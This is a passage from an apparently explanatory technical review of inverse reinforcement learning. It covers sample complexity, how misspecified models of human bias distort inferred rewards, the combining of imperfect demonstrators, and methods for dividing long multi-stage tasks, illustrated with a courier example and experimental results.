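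One of their examples has four states. The courier starts in a waiting area and at each step has a 1/n chance of reaching a fork, where n is the number of demonstrations. One turn leads to a good place and the other to a bad place, and the courier stays in whichever place it reaches for the rest of the run. The expert always makes the same turn at a given step, but may turn left at step 10 and right at step 11.

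At about 37% of the steps, none of the n demonstrations reaches the fork, so the learner doesn't know which way the expert would turn. For 100 steps, that leaves about 37 unknown turns. Wrong guesses in opposite directions partly cancel, so the typical error in the estimated chance of ending in the good place is about 3/n. For 10,000 steps, it is about 30/n. The error is proportional to √H/n, where H is the number of steps, and no method can achieve a lower order of error for an arbitrary expert.

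If only the good place has a reward, an optimal expert must turn towards it every time, so one recorded turn determines all the unknown ones.

The proof also covers cases where the reward is less obvious. At the fork, the learner turns towards the good place with a probability equal to the share of recorded visits in which the expert did so. The learner's chance of ending in the good place, averaged over all the sets of demonstrations it might have received, is within about 1/n of the expert's. With an arbitrary expert, large gains and losses could cancel out in this average. But no learner can outperform an optimal expert, so there are no gains to offset the losses, and a small average loss means that large losses are rare.

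Rajaraman and colleagues extended this to every task with three states and a reward only at the last step. If the expert is optimal, then with 99% probability the loss is of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, however long the task is. Without that assumption, the loss can be of order √H/n. The method matches the expert's chance of reaching one chosen state at one chosen time. It is not known whether a single policy can do this for all states at once, so it is unclear how far the benefit extends to larger tasks.

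If the learner doesn't know the transition rule, assuming the expert is optimal doesn't improve the worst-case loss, which can still be of order |S|H²/n. In a state that no demonstration visited, the learner can't tell where any of the actions lead, so knowing that the expert would take the best one doesn't help.

These results are about matching the expert's performance, and they don't show how many demonstrations it takes to recover the reward. Rajaraman and colleagues link them to practical IRL. They say that Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial method uses the expert's optimality while Ho and Ermon's doesn't, and suggest that using optimality could help considerably in long tasks.

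### Mistakes that follow a pattern

People often repeat the same mistake. They may plan only a few steps ahead or act on a false belief, and the Boltzmann model treats the resulting behavior as evidence of a preference.

Suppose a courier has time either to stop for coffee, worth 1 point, or to make a delivery 20 steps away, worth 5 points. A Boltzmann-rational courier who considers the whole errand would choose the delivery 98% of the time. But this courier looks only ten steps ahead, and so ignores the delivery and chooses coffee with odds of 2.7 to 1. A learner that assumes the courier considers the whole errand infers that coffee is worth 1 point more than the delivery, when it is worth 4 points less.

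With 100 demonstrations, the learner wrongly estimates this difference as 1 point, give or take 0.23. Increasing the number to 10,000 narrows the uncertainty to 0.02 but doesn't correct the estimate.

This error depends on the length of the task. If the delivery were only eight steps away, the courier would take it into account and act as the model predicts. A model of the expert that works on short tasks can therefore fail on long ones.

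False beliefs can have the same effect. A courier who wrongly thinks the left corridor is flooded will avoid it every day, and the learner will infer that the courier dislikes that corridor.

### Can behaviour alone separate goals from biases?

A learner might try to infer the courier's goals and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone isn't enough for this. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which is the procedure that turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. To keep the problem separate from a shortage of data, they assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy and the transition rule. Many explanations still fit:

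- The courier wants to deliver the parcel and plans fairly well, with some biases.
- The courier wants nothing and follows a fixed set of habits.
- The courier gets a point for taking whatever action the policy prescribes, and always takes the action that pays most immediately.
- The courier wants the opposite of what the first explanation says, and plans in exactly the opposite way too.

Every reward function fits the observed policy, because some planner will turn it into that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much the learner could lose as a result. Whatever policy it follows, there is a reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

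When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the habits explanation contains little besides the policy. Every other explanation must also contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity can't be used to tell whether the courier wants the parcel to arrive or to be lost.

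They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get these from observation alone.

The weakest step in the argument is their conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the habits explanation. They point out that a full account of human biases needs a great deal of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple formula for it. But human behaviour is also complex, and real goals and real planning may be the shortest way to generate it. If so, the habits explanation would be slightly longer than the sensible one.

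The same argument would also be a problem for physics. An empty universe with a law that lists everything that will ever happen fits all observations, yet physicists still find simplicity useful. The comparison isn't perfect, because physicists can test their theories by prediction, whereas all the explanations of the courier predict the same actions and differ only in what they imply the courier wants.

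Neither reply rules out the reversed explanation, which is about as short as the sensible one. Assuming that people usually act for their goals and not against them would rule it out, and few would object to this assumption. It is harder to say how many more assumptions a learner needs, because slightly altered versions of the bad explanations may satisfy each new one.

### When the model of the expert is slightly wrong

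Engineers choose a model of the expert and hope it is close enough to the real one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches between the two are harmless. Their analysis assumes unlimited data, so more demonstrations can't remove the errors they find.

A learner that assumes strict optimality has no guarantee if the expert departs from optimal behavior at all. The Boltzmann model used in Bayesian IRL still leads to a reward with the correct optimal policy, as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best one most often. The courier who stumbles 1% of the time meets this condition, so the learner underestimates how bad the canal is but still plans to stay out of it. The short-sighted courier doesn't meet it, because that courier chooses coffee more often than the best action.

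Some uses of the reward require the learner to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best one. If the learner assumes the human follows either the Boltzmann or the maximum causal entropy model, the only error in that assumption that preserves the ranking is a wrong temperature.

None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policy if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition rule. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the resulting errors can be. Its measure of the distance between two rewards ignores differences that don't affect how policies rank, such as shaping and scale. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Without restrictions on the reward, any error in the discount factor or transition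 rule, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already very large.

Shaping helps explain why. Suppose the courier's discount factor is 0.99 but the learner assumes 0.98. The learner can't rule out a reward that includes shaping with a potential of 1,000 on every lit square, because the shaping terms cancel at 0.98. If an engineer then plans with the correct factor of 0.99, the terms no longer cancel, and each visit to a lit square subtracts 10 points. A smaller error in the discount factor can produce the same penalty if the potential is larger.

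This worst case can happen only if the reward is flexible enough to contain huge potentials. The two-number reward for deliveries and steps can't contain them. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. But the discount factor matters more in longer tasks. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the effective horizon, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes it.

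Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny change in the expert's action probabilities can nearly reverse the inferred reward, which can happen when the expert is almost indifferent. If the front door is worth 0.01 points more than the side door, a Boltzmann-rational courier uses it 50.25% of the time. If a slight habit reduces this to 49.75%, the learner infers that the side door is worth 0.01 points more. The distance between the true and inferred rewards is 1, the largest possible, but this courier loses only 0.01 points by using the wrong door. The mistake would matter more if the courier cared a lot about the door but chose almost at random.

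Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They found that under some conditions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so halving the model's error halves the bound. They also found that small biases, if chosen to do as much damage as possible, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward. They tested their theory in control tasks with simulated and human data.

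Skalse and Abate object to two of these conditions. The first is that a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false because of ambiguities such as shaping. The second is that the fit worsens quickly enough in every direction away from the best reward, and Hong and colleagues don't establish how often this holds in practice. The papers also measure error differently. In the two-door example, the estimated difference is off by only 0.02 points, which is small by Hong and colleagues' measure, but this error reverses the preference.

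### Modelling the bias or learning it

A learner can allow for a human's bias if its model of the human includes that bias. For example, if the model includes the fact that the courier with the coffee looks only ten steps ahead, the learner correctly infers that coffee is worth 1 point and draws no conclusion about the value of the delivery. To infer that value, it needs recordings of choices the courier made within ten steps of the door.

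Biased behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a person who has to pass a dangerous hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the learner can't tell which reward that is. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. To benefit from this, the learner has to model the bias correctly. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can give worse results than ignoring the demonstrations.

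Engineers rarely know exactly which biases an expert has. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn them from data with a neural network that could adapt its way of planning to the demonstrator's. This sometimes produced better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than a standard planning algorithm, and this loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit. The method also needed outside information, either examples where the learner already knew the reward or an assumption that the demonstrator was close to noisily rational. This need is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

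### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require someone to set an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, instead of modelling the demonstrators' mistakes. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. The rewards for all state–action pairs add up to 1, and the shortfall is a discounted average per step. All the conditions are linear, so a linear program can search the remaining rewards.

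Suppose a building has three doors, and only the front door has a reward, worth 1. Two couriers each use the front door half the time. The rest of the time, one uses the side door and the other uses the back door. Each earns half of the possible reward, so the limit on each courier's shortfall is 0.5. The first courier's behaviour alone can't rule out that the whole reward is at the side door, because the shortfall would also be 0.5. But the second courier never uses the side door and would fall short by 1, so the learner can discard that reward. Together, the couriers narrow down the possible rewards even though neither behaves optimally.

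If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards or removes the true reward. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees the set will shrink. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 100 state–action pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on other pairs, a limit below 0.2/100, or 0.002, is enough.

They measure how close the set is to the right one by the most that a truly optimal expert would fall short under any reward still in the set. They prove two bounds on this shortfall.

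The first is useful when the demonstrators, or some mixture of them, spend their time almost as an optimal expert would. If a mixture spends 5% of its time on the wrong state–action pairs, its visit frequencies differ from the optimal expert's by a total of 0.1, with 0.05 from missing visits and 0.05 from extra ones. If the average limit for that mixture is 0.02, the bound is 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12.

The second bound doesn't need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but together they must cover enough of the task. Suppose that under a correct reward, a demonstrator's total falls short of the best possible total by nearly the declared limit. An incorrect reward that raises the best possible total by more than it raises the demonstrator's will increase this shortfall. If the shortfall then exceeds the limit, the incorrect reward is ruled out. The proof requires each seriously wrong reward to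 be ruled out in this way by at least one demonstrator. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough.

If a limit is too low, the learner may discard the true reward, and if it is too high, the demonstrations rule out very few rewards. Setting it correctly requires judging how well the demonstrator performs under a reward that nobody has written down, and that judgment is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and gradually tightening them while checking the learner's performance.

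They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals, ignored the others, and provided 100 demonstrations of 40 steps. The table shows how far an optimal expert would fall short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps. Lower numbers are better.

| What the demonstrators knew | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
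|---|---|---|---|
| Each new one knew one more portal than the last | Combined limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each new one knew one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knew a single, different portal | Combined limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knew a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Kim and colleagues gave every demonstrator the same limit of 0.1, and the maximum entropy learner used the same noise setting for everyone, so neither method had information about who was more skilled. When each demonstrator knew a different portal to use as a shortcut, 19 out of 20 walked past any given portal. A learner that pools the recordings infers from this that the portal isn't worth taking. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 2,000 reduced the maximum entropy learner's error by only 0.014.

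## Why are tasks with many stages harder, and does dividing them help?

A walking robot that can keep its balance for 1,000 steps has a good chance of managing 2,000, because it repeats the same few movements. Similarly, longer corridors would add steps to the courier's task but no new kind of decision. A second locked door would change the task more, because the courier would have to find another key and couldn't deliver the parcel until both doors were open.

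A *stage* is a part of a task that has its own subgoal and that the courier must finish before the next part counts. The original errand has three stages: fetching the key, opening the door and delivering the parcel. Two 600-step tasks can differ a lot in difficulty if one has three stages and the other has thirty.

### Remembering what is done

Suppose the courier works on a grid of 100 squares and has ten errands to do in any order. The best next step depends on the courier's square and on which errands remain. Each errand is done or not, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 states. If the order is fixed, the number of finished errands determines which ones remain. That number runs from 0 to 10, so there are 100 × 11 = 1,100 states.

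If the state leaves out progress, the expert's actions seem contradictory. Suppose a corridor has a key at the left end and a door at the right. In every recording, the courier crosses the middle square twice, going left without the key and right with it. If the state includes only the courier's square, the data contain as many steps left as right from the middle, so a Boltzmann model rates both directions as equally good. More demonstrations only reinforce this mistake. A reward that depends only on position can't express the rule that the door counts only after the key.

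Storing the whole history would remove the contradiction, but even a 60-step run has far too many possible histories. A list of finished stages is much shorter, and once the state includes it, the reward can stay simple. The reward needs only ten weights, one for each errand, whether there are 1,100 states or 102,400, so the extra states mainly make planning and practice more work. If nobody has told the learner which events count as progress, it needs more from the demonstrations because it has to infer those events too.

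### When every stage has to succeed

If a task has ten stages, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To succeed 90% of the time overall, the learner can fail at each stage only about 1% of the time.

Each full demonstration contains every stage once, so n demonstrations give n examples of each stage. Suppose ten demonstrations are enough to reduce a single stage's failure rate to 10%. If that rate falls in proportion to 1/n, a ten-stage task needs about 95 demonstrations to reach the same overall failure rate, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of stages. If the rate falls in proportion to 1/√n, the ten-stage task needs about 910, and the number needed grows roughly with the square of the number of stages.

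These figures assume that failures are independent. The overall failure rate can never exceed the sum of the stages' failure rates, so 1% per stage is always good enough, but it may be stricter than necessary. If a loose grip on the parcel causes every failure, the same runs may go wrong at all ten stages, and the overall success rate could be as high as 95%. A mistake in one stage can also affect later ones. A courier who picks up the key awkwardly completes that stage but may then fumble at the door. Engineers who test each stage separately from a tidy start will therefore overestimate how often the whole task succeeds.

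A task needs fewer demonstrations when its stages resemble each other. If the task is to open ten identical doors and the learner uses one rule for all of them, each recording contains ten examples of opening a door. If the failure rate falls as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of doors. If the rate falls as 1/√n, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of doors. The learner also completes more runs if it can notice a failure and try again. If each attempt at a stage fails 5% of the time, allowing one retry with the same odds cuts the failure rate per stage to 0.25%, and the learner completes all ten stages in 97.5% of runs.

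### A reward that comes only at the end

Suppose the delivery earns 100 points, nothing else earns any, and γ = 0.98. At d steps from delivery, the delivery is worth 100 × 0.98^d points to the courier, and standing still for one step reduces this by 2%. Under the usual formula in Bayesian IRL, the odds that the courier walks on rather than stands still are 7 to 1 at one step from delivery, 1.8 to 1 at 60 steps, and 1.04 to 1 at 200 steps.

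Under this model, the early part of a long recording should look almost aimless, so it gives little evidence about the goal. If the real courier is as purposeful at the start as at the end, a reward for delivery alone can't fit both parts well. Separate rewards for the key, the door and the delivery would fit better.

A late reward also slows practice, because a learner that tries actions at random may never complete a delivery and so never receive any reward.

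### Finding stages from changes in motion

In parallel parking, a driver who pulls up in the wrong place may discover the mistake only when the car backs in and misses the space. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, used this task to test an algorithm that finds stages in the demonstrations:

1. Cut each recording into short windows, and group windows that show the same kind of motion.
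2. Mark each moment when a recording passes from one group to another.
3. Cluster the marked moments from all the recordings by place and time. Each cluster becomes a subgoal.
4. Add a flag to the state for each subgoal. A flag switches on only if the learner reaches that subgoal after the one before it.

The learner then runs maximum entropy IRL with the flags as extra features and practises with the reward it finds. Since the flags can only switch on in order, ten flags have 11 possible settings instead of 1,024.

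The algorithm assumes that a new stage begins where the motion changes, and that this happens consistently across the demonstrations. That is reasonable for a robot arm, which usually moves differently once it touches or grips something, but less so for the courier, who also changes direction at every corner.

One test used a grid with two goals on either side of a narrow passage, where the second goal gave a reward only after a visit to the first. With five demonstrations, the best total reward a learner reached was 0.99 with ordinary IRL and 1.84 with HIRL. This is the result to expect from the memory problem, because the best direction in the passage depends on whether the learner has already reached the first goal.

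In the parking task, the car had 200 steps to park, and its steering was slightly unreliable. HIRL found two intermediate subgoals, one for positioning the car and one for turning it before reversing. The table shows how often each method parked successfully after five demonstrations. The last column gives the results when the learner couldn't observe the car's speed, which made it harder to tell whether the car was pulling up or backing in.

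| Method | Speed visible, 1,250 practice runs | Speed hidden, 2,000 practice runs |
|---|---|---|
| HIRL | 93% | 86% |
| Baseline without stages | 60% | under 10% |
| Behaviour cloning (no practice) | 17% | under 10% |

When the car's speed was visible, dividing the task mostly sped up learning. The best success rate at any point in training was 95% for ordinary IRL and 97% for HIRL. When speed was hidden, the best rates were 44% and 96%, so ordinary IRL seems to have lacked information that more training couldn't supply.

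Krishnan and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations. Behaviour cloning needed 40 demonstrations to park as well as HIRL did after 250 practice runs. In a second task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, HIRL was limited to 100,000 practice steps, and cloning overtook it only after 25 demonstrations. These comparisons show that practice can replace some demonstrations, but they don't separate the benefit of practice from the benefit of dividing the task into stages.

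Dividing a task can also make learning slower. In a maze with only one route to the exit, ordinary IRL had already found a reward that led along the route, and adding stages made practice 60% slower. In another test, the learner had to collect a reward in a second room and return to the start. The best scores were 1.75 with simple rewards at the end of each stage, 1.58 with HIRL and 0.76 with IRL without stages, so dividing the task helped, but using IRL to learn the rewards did not.

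These experiments support dividing tasks that have a few stages. They can't show how many more demonstrations a learner needs for each extra stage, because none of them increased the number of stages while keeping everything else the same.

### A separate reward for each stage

*SWIRL*, a 2016 paper by Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, describes a related algorithm that cuts the task into shorter parts and learns a local reward for each. In one version, the learner loses points according to its squared distance from the next subgoal:

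reward = −(s − m)ᵀ C (s − m)

Here, s is a list of numbers describing the current state, m is the centre of the next subgoal, and C is a table of weights. The learner gives more weight to features that varied little in that part of the demonstrations. If the courier always holds the parcel level on the stairs but carries it at any angle in the corridor, the reward penalises tilting much more heavily on the stairs than in the corridor. This version needs only the recorded states, not the actions.

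SWIRL assumes that every demonstration succeeds and visits the same subgoals in the same order. It discards a possible subgoal if any demonstration lacks the corresponding change in motion. Extra demonstrations can therefore help remove accidental changes, but one expert who works in a different order could make the algorithm discard a real subgoal.

With five demonstrations, SWIRL came within 20% of its best score in both parking and the pendulum task, while behaviour cloning needed more than ten times as many to perform comparably. The algorithm later ran on a surgical robot that had to grasp a sheet of gauze, lift it and pull it flat. From fifteen demonstrations, averaging about 48 actions each, it identified four stages: reaching, grasping, lifting and tensioning. A single cloned policy reached the gauze but failed to grasp it. Separate policies cloned for each stage from the same demonstrations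 completed the task, so dividing it helped here even before the robot used any learned reward. The robot then practised 100 times with the learned rewards, which made the gauze flatter.

The division may not carry over to a new environment, however. If someone puts an obstacle where a subgoal used to be, the learner keeps trying to reach a place it can't get to.

### Stages as options

Adversarial imitation can divide a task into *options*, which are short policies with their own rules for stopping. The courier might have one option for fetching and another for delivering, with a higher-level policy that chooses between them. The classifier then compares the learner with the expert on the current option as well as the state and action. It can therefore penalise the learner for walking towards the door when it should still be fetching the key, even though the expert often walks that way later.

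The recordings don't include the expert's options, so the learner has to estimate them and revise its estimates as its policies improve. This approach doesn't assume that a stage begins with a change in motion or that every expert follows the same order. But the engineer usually has to choose the number of options, and an option that helps the learner imitate the expert may not correspond to a real stage. For example, the learner might use one option for left turns and another for right turns.

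### Inferring stages from the expert's choices

The contradiction in the corridor can reveal a stage of the task. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses such contradictions to infer a *reward machine*, a diagram of a task's progress. Each node represents a point the task has reached. Events such as "at the key" move the task from one node to another, and each event can earn a reward.

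If the courier behaves differently in the same square after two different histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. The learner passes all such pairs of histories to a program that solves logical constraints. The program tries to satisfy them with a one-node machine, then a two-node machine, and so on until it succeeds. Ordinary IRL then infers the rewards.

In one test, the expert patrolled four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order on a 16-square grid. Histories of up to six steps were enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its nodes. Shehab and colleagues also proved that the learner never needs histories longer than the number of squares times the square of the maximum number of nodes, which is 16 × 4² = 256 steps for this patrol. When the true machine and an inferred one run side by side, there are only 256 possible combinations of a square, a true node and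 an inferred node, so a longer history must repeat one. Cutting out the steps between the repeats gives a shorter history that leaves both machines at the same final nodes.

If the time spent in each room doesn't matter, the learner can shorten a history such as AAABC to ABC. In the patrol, this cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 without changing the answer. Extra steps within a stage then don't make the learner's problem any larger, but an extra stage still adds a node.

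The method doesn't depend on how the expert moves, but someone has to label the squares and set a maximum number of nodes. It also has trouble distinguishing success from failure when the expert behaves the same way after both. In a block-stacking task, the expert acted at random both after completing the stack and after making a mistake that ruled out any further reward. More than 1,000 machines fitted this behaviour.

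*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removed the need for labels, but the learner then has to consider many more histories. For the patrol, histories of up to nine steps gave 382,000 sequences and 414 million pairs that had to lead to different nodes. The researchers therefore asked about pairs of histories on which about half of the remaining candidate machines disagreed, so that an answer could eliminate up to half of those machines. In 97% of trials, this method found the right machine by a depth of 13 steps, using about 10,000 sequences and 292,000 pairs.

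The guarantees in both papers assume that the learner knows the expert's action probabilities after each history. Estimating these could take a great many demonstrations. To tell a 60% chance of turning left from a 50% chance, a learner needs about 200 visits to the same square after each of the two histories, and the number of histories grows exponentially with their length.

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) work directly from expert behaviour, adding the history to the demonstration and searching for the most probable reward machine. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a learner that represents the expert's intention as a short program with subgoals and rules about their order. The learner is meant to do this from only a few demonstrations.

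### Matching a few steps at a time

Another way to shorten a task is to ignore its stages and plan a fixed number of steps ahead. James MacGlashan and Michael Littman introduced this method, called receding-horizon IRL, in 2015 as a compromise between copying single actions and planning the whole task. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022) presents a version for robots with continuous movements.

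At each step, the learner simulates many random control sequences of K steps and gives more weight to those with a low cost (a reward with the sign reversed) under its current estimate of the costs. It compares the resulting states with the next K states in the demonstrations, lowers the cost of the expert's states, and raises the cost of the states it simulated. It then takes one step and repeats. The learner doesn't need recordings of the expert's actions, but it needs a simulator that can restart from any state along the way.

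Xu, Gao and Hsu proved a bound on how errors in these windows add up. Suppose the mismatch with the expert in each window, measured by a standard quantity called KL divergence, is less than ε. Over a task of T steps, the difference between the learner's and the expert's distributions of visited states is then less than

T√(ε/2)

The distance in this result can't exceed 1, so for a 1,000-step task the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000002. The authors conclude that the extra total cost also grows in proportion to T. But the distance describes the share of time spent in each state, so it limits the average cost per step, and summing over all T steps introduces another factor of T. The theorem also assumes a given mismatch in each window and doesn't establish how many demonstrations are needed to achieve it.

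The method was tested on six control tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps. Without noise, it earned 95% of the expert's score with a one-legged hopping robot and 99% with a two-legged walker, both over 1,000 steps. With a simulated racing car controlled from images, it earned only 40%, compared with 9% for the best competing method. These tasks are long, but they mostly repeat the same kind of movement and have no sequence of subgoals like the courier's.

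The window length, K, made a large difference for the hopping robot. With K = 5, the robot improved quickly but stopped at a score of about 1,100. With K = 20, it reached about 3,070 and passed 3,000 in fewer than a million practice steps. With K = 100, it reached only about 3,080 and needed more than ten million steps to pass 3,000.

A fixed window removes the need to decide where stages begin, but it assumes that an action's benefit appears within K steps. Suppose the courier's learner plans 20 steps ahead and the door is 30 steps beyond the key. Fetching the key then has no benefit within the window, so the learner can explain the detour only by assigning reward to the key itself. That reward might still produce good deliveries, but it could also send the courier to fetch a key when the door is already open. The learner also still needs a record of progress, because a reward based only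 on position would draw the courier to the key just as strongly on the way back.

### Planning with a shorter horizon than the expert

A learner can also keep planning over the whole task but discount distant rewards more heavily than the expert does. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this often improves imitation when data are scarce. They explain it with a bound on how much less the learner earns than the expert:

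2R/(1−γ̂)² · √( log(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N ) + R(γ₀−γ̂) / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂))

R is the largest reward for one step, γ₀ is the expert's discount factor, and γ̂ is the learner's, which is no larger than γ₀. N is the number of state–action pairs, not demonstrations, and |S| is the number of states. Π is the set of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward when the discount factor is γ̂, and δ is the chance that the bound fails.

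The part of the bound before the plus sign is the error from having too little data. It grows with γ̂, because a learner that looks further ahead can explain the same demonstrations with more policies and may choose one that fits them by chance. The rest of the bound is the error from planning too short-sightedly, and it falls to zero when γ̂ = γ₀.

For example, with 100 states, five actions, a million recorded pairs, R = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ₀ = 0.99, if Π contains every deterministic policy, the bound is 184 points for γ̂ = 0.99, 86 for γ̂ = 0.96 and 98 for γ̂ = 0.5. The bound is lowest at an intermediate γ̂, but it is very loose, since no policy can lose more than 100 points.

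The argument behind the bound also has problems. It includes a proof that Π grows with γ̂ and contains a single policy when γ̂ = 0, but this result holds only if all the allowed reward functions agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. Otherwise, even a learner that ignores the future could explain any policy with a reward function that gives a point for each action the policy takes. The proof of the bound also uses McDiarmid's inequality, which can show that an estimate gets more accurate as N grows if each sample's influence shrinks fast enough. But the proof lets one sample change the estimate by a fixed amount however large N is, so the 1/√N rate doesn't follow from the argument as written.

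The experiments are better evidence. They covered four kinds of task, with ten random environments of each kind:

- a 10-by-10 grid with four rewarding squares
- a 15-by-15 grid with six rewarding squares
- a grid where the reward is a weighted sum of features of nearby objects
- a grid where the reward depends on those features in a more complicated way

Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu tested the linear programming and maximum entropy methods with different values of the learner's discount factor, γ̂, and counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's. The expert's discount factor was 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. In all four kinds of task, both methods made the fewest errors with γ̂ below 0.99. With little data, errors usually fell as γ̂ rose, then increased sharply.

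The best γ̂ was high when there were very few recorded pairs, because the learner had to extend what it had seen to many unvisited states. It fell with more data and rose again with still more. An engineer can choose γ̂ without knowing the true reward by fitting each candidate on 80% of the recorded pairs and counting errors on the other 20%. This worked almost as well as choosing γ̂ with knowledge of the expert's action in every state.

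These tasks have several goals, but the learner doesn't have to reach one before another counts. The results therefore support shortening the horizon in long tasks, but they don't cover tasks with stages. If the courier's learner uses γ̂ = 0.9, a 100-point delivery 60 steps away is worth 0.18 points at the start. The learner would probably have to give the key its own reward to explain why the courier fetches it. That could lead to fewer wrong actions on the old map but make the inferred reward less accurate.

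## What happens in experiments when task length or the number of demonstrations is varied?

Most IRL experiments that bear on sample complexity vary the number of demonstrations but not the length of the task. Xu and colleagues varied both in 2022, and noted that few earlier papers had mentioned the effect of length. The recent tests on long robot tasks use behaviour cloning, so they provide only indirect evidence about IRL.

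### Early tests with few demonstrations

In 2004, Abbeel and Ng tested their feature-matching method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks of 16 by 16 squares with one feature for each block. About nine in ten blocks had no reward, and the rest had random positive rewards. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the learner in a random direction. The discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps. The learner knew the transition rule.

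The experiments compared IRL with three ways of copying an optimal expert. The simplest repeats the expert's action in any square where a demonstration shows one and moves at random everywhere else. The other two use a single rule for each block. One picks each action as often as the expert did in that block, and the other always picks the expert's most common action there.

IRL came close to the expert's score after a few demonstrations, while the copying methods needed far more. Simple copying must learn what to do in each of 16,384 squares. A run of about 100 steps visits at most about 100 squares, so seeing them all would take about 164 demonstrations even if none overlapped. The block rules beat simple copying at first but never reached the expert's score, because a single rule per block can't express the best policy. IRL has only 64 totals to estimate, and it needed even fewer demonstrations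 when Abbeel and Ng told it which blocks had a reward.

Their own formula gives a much higher number, about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features, δ = 0.05 and a permitted loss of 10% of the highest possible total.

However, the scoring favoured IRL because Abbeel and Ng reported the score of the best of the policies the algorithm produced. In a real application, someone would have to find that policy without knowing the true reward.

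Abbeel and Ng's other test used one demonstration for each of five driving styles. In each demonstration, one of them drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway for two minutes, which the simulator recorded as 1,200 steps. Fifteen features described the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. After running the algorithm for 30 rounds, they chose a policy by inspecting the results.

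The learner imitated all five styles recognisably. In the careful style, the driver and the learner both spent 60% of the time in the right lane. The driver never crashed, and the learner was in a collision 0.01% of the time. In the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible, the driver was in a collision 11.7% of the time and the learner 13.3%. Their lane choices differed more, with the driver in the middle lane 47% of the time and the learner 32%.

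One two-minute recording was enough to imitate a driving style, probably because two minutes of overtaking contain many similar decisions. The inferred rewards were less reliable than the imitation. The careful driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the learner gave the two lanes almost equal weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077.

### One demonstration and longer runs

Ho and Ermon's 2016 experiments are the usual evidence that adversarial imitation can handle long tasks. According to Xu and colleagues' summary, adversarial methods nearly matched the expert over 1,000 steps after a single demonstration, but behavioural cloning did not. Feature matching, the method from 2004, also came close under these conditions, so the success didn't depend on Ho and Ermon's new classifier.

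The demonstrations in these experiments contained unusually little data, with only about 50 state–action pairs from each run. This hurts cloning more than it hurts a method that matches average behaviour. Cloning loses 95% of its training examples when it gets 50 steps out of 1,000. But a walking robot repeats the same few movements, so 50 steps spread over a run give nearly as good an estimate of its average behaviour as all 1,000 do. With complete recordings, the gap between the methods might have been smaller.

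Xu and colleagues compared cloning with TV-AIL on Hopper, the one-legged robot. The table shows how many points each learner scored below the expert, averaged over five repetitions. A negative number means the learner beat the expert.

| Demonstrations | Steps per run | Loss with cloning | Loss with TV-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
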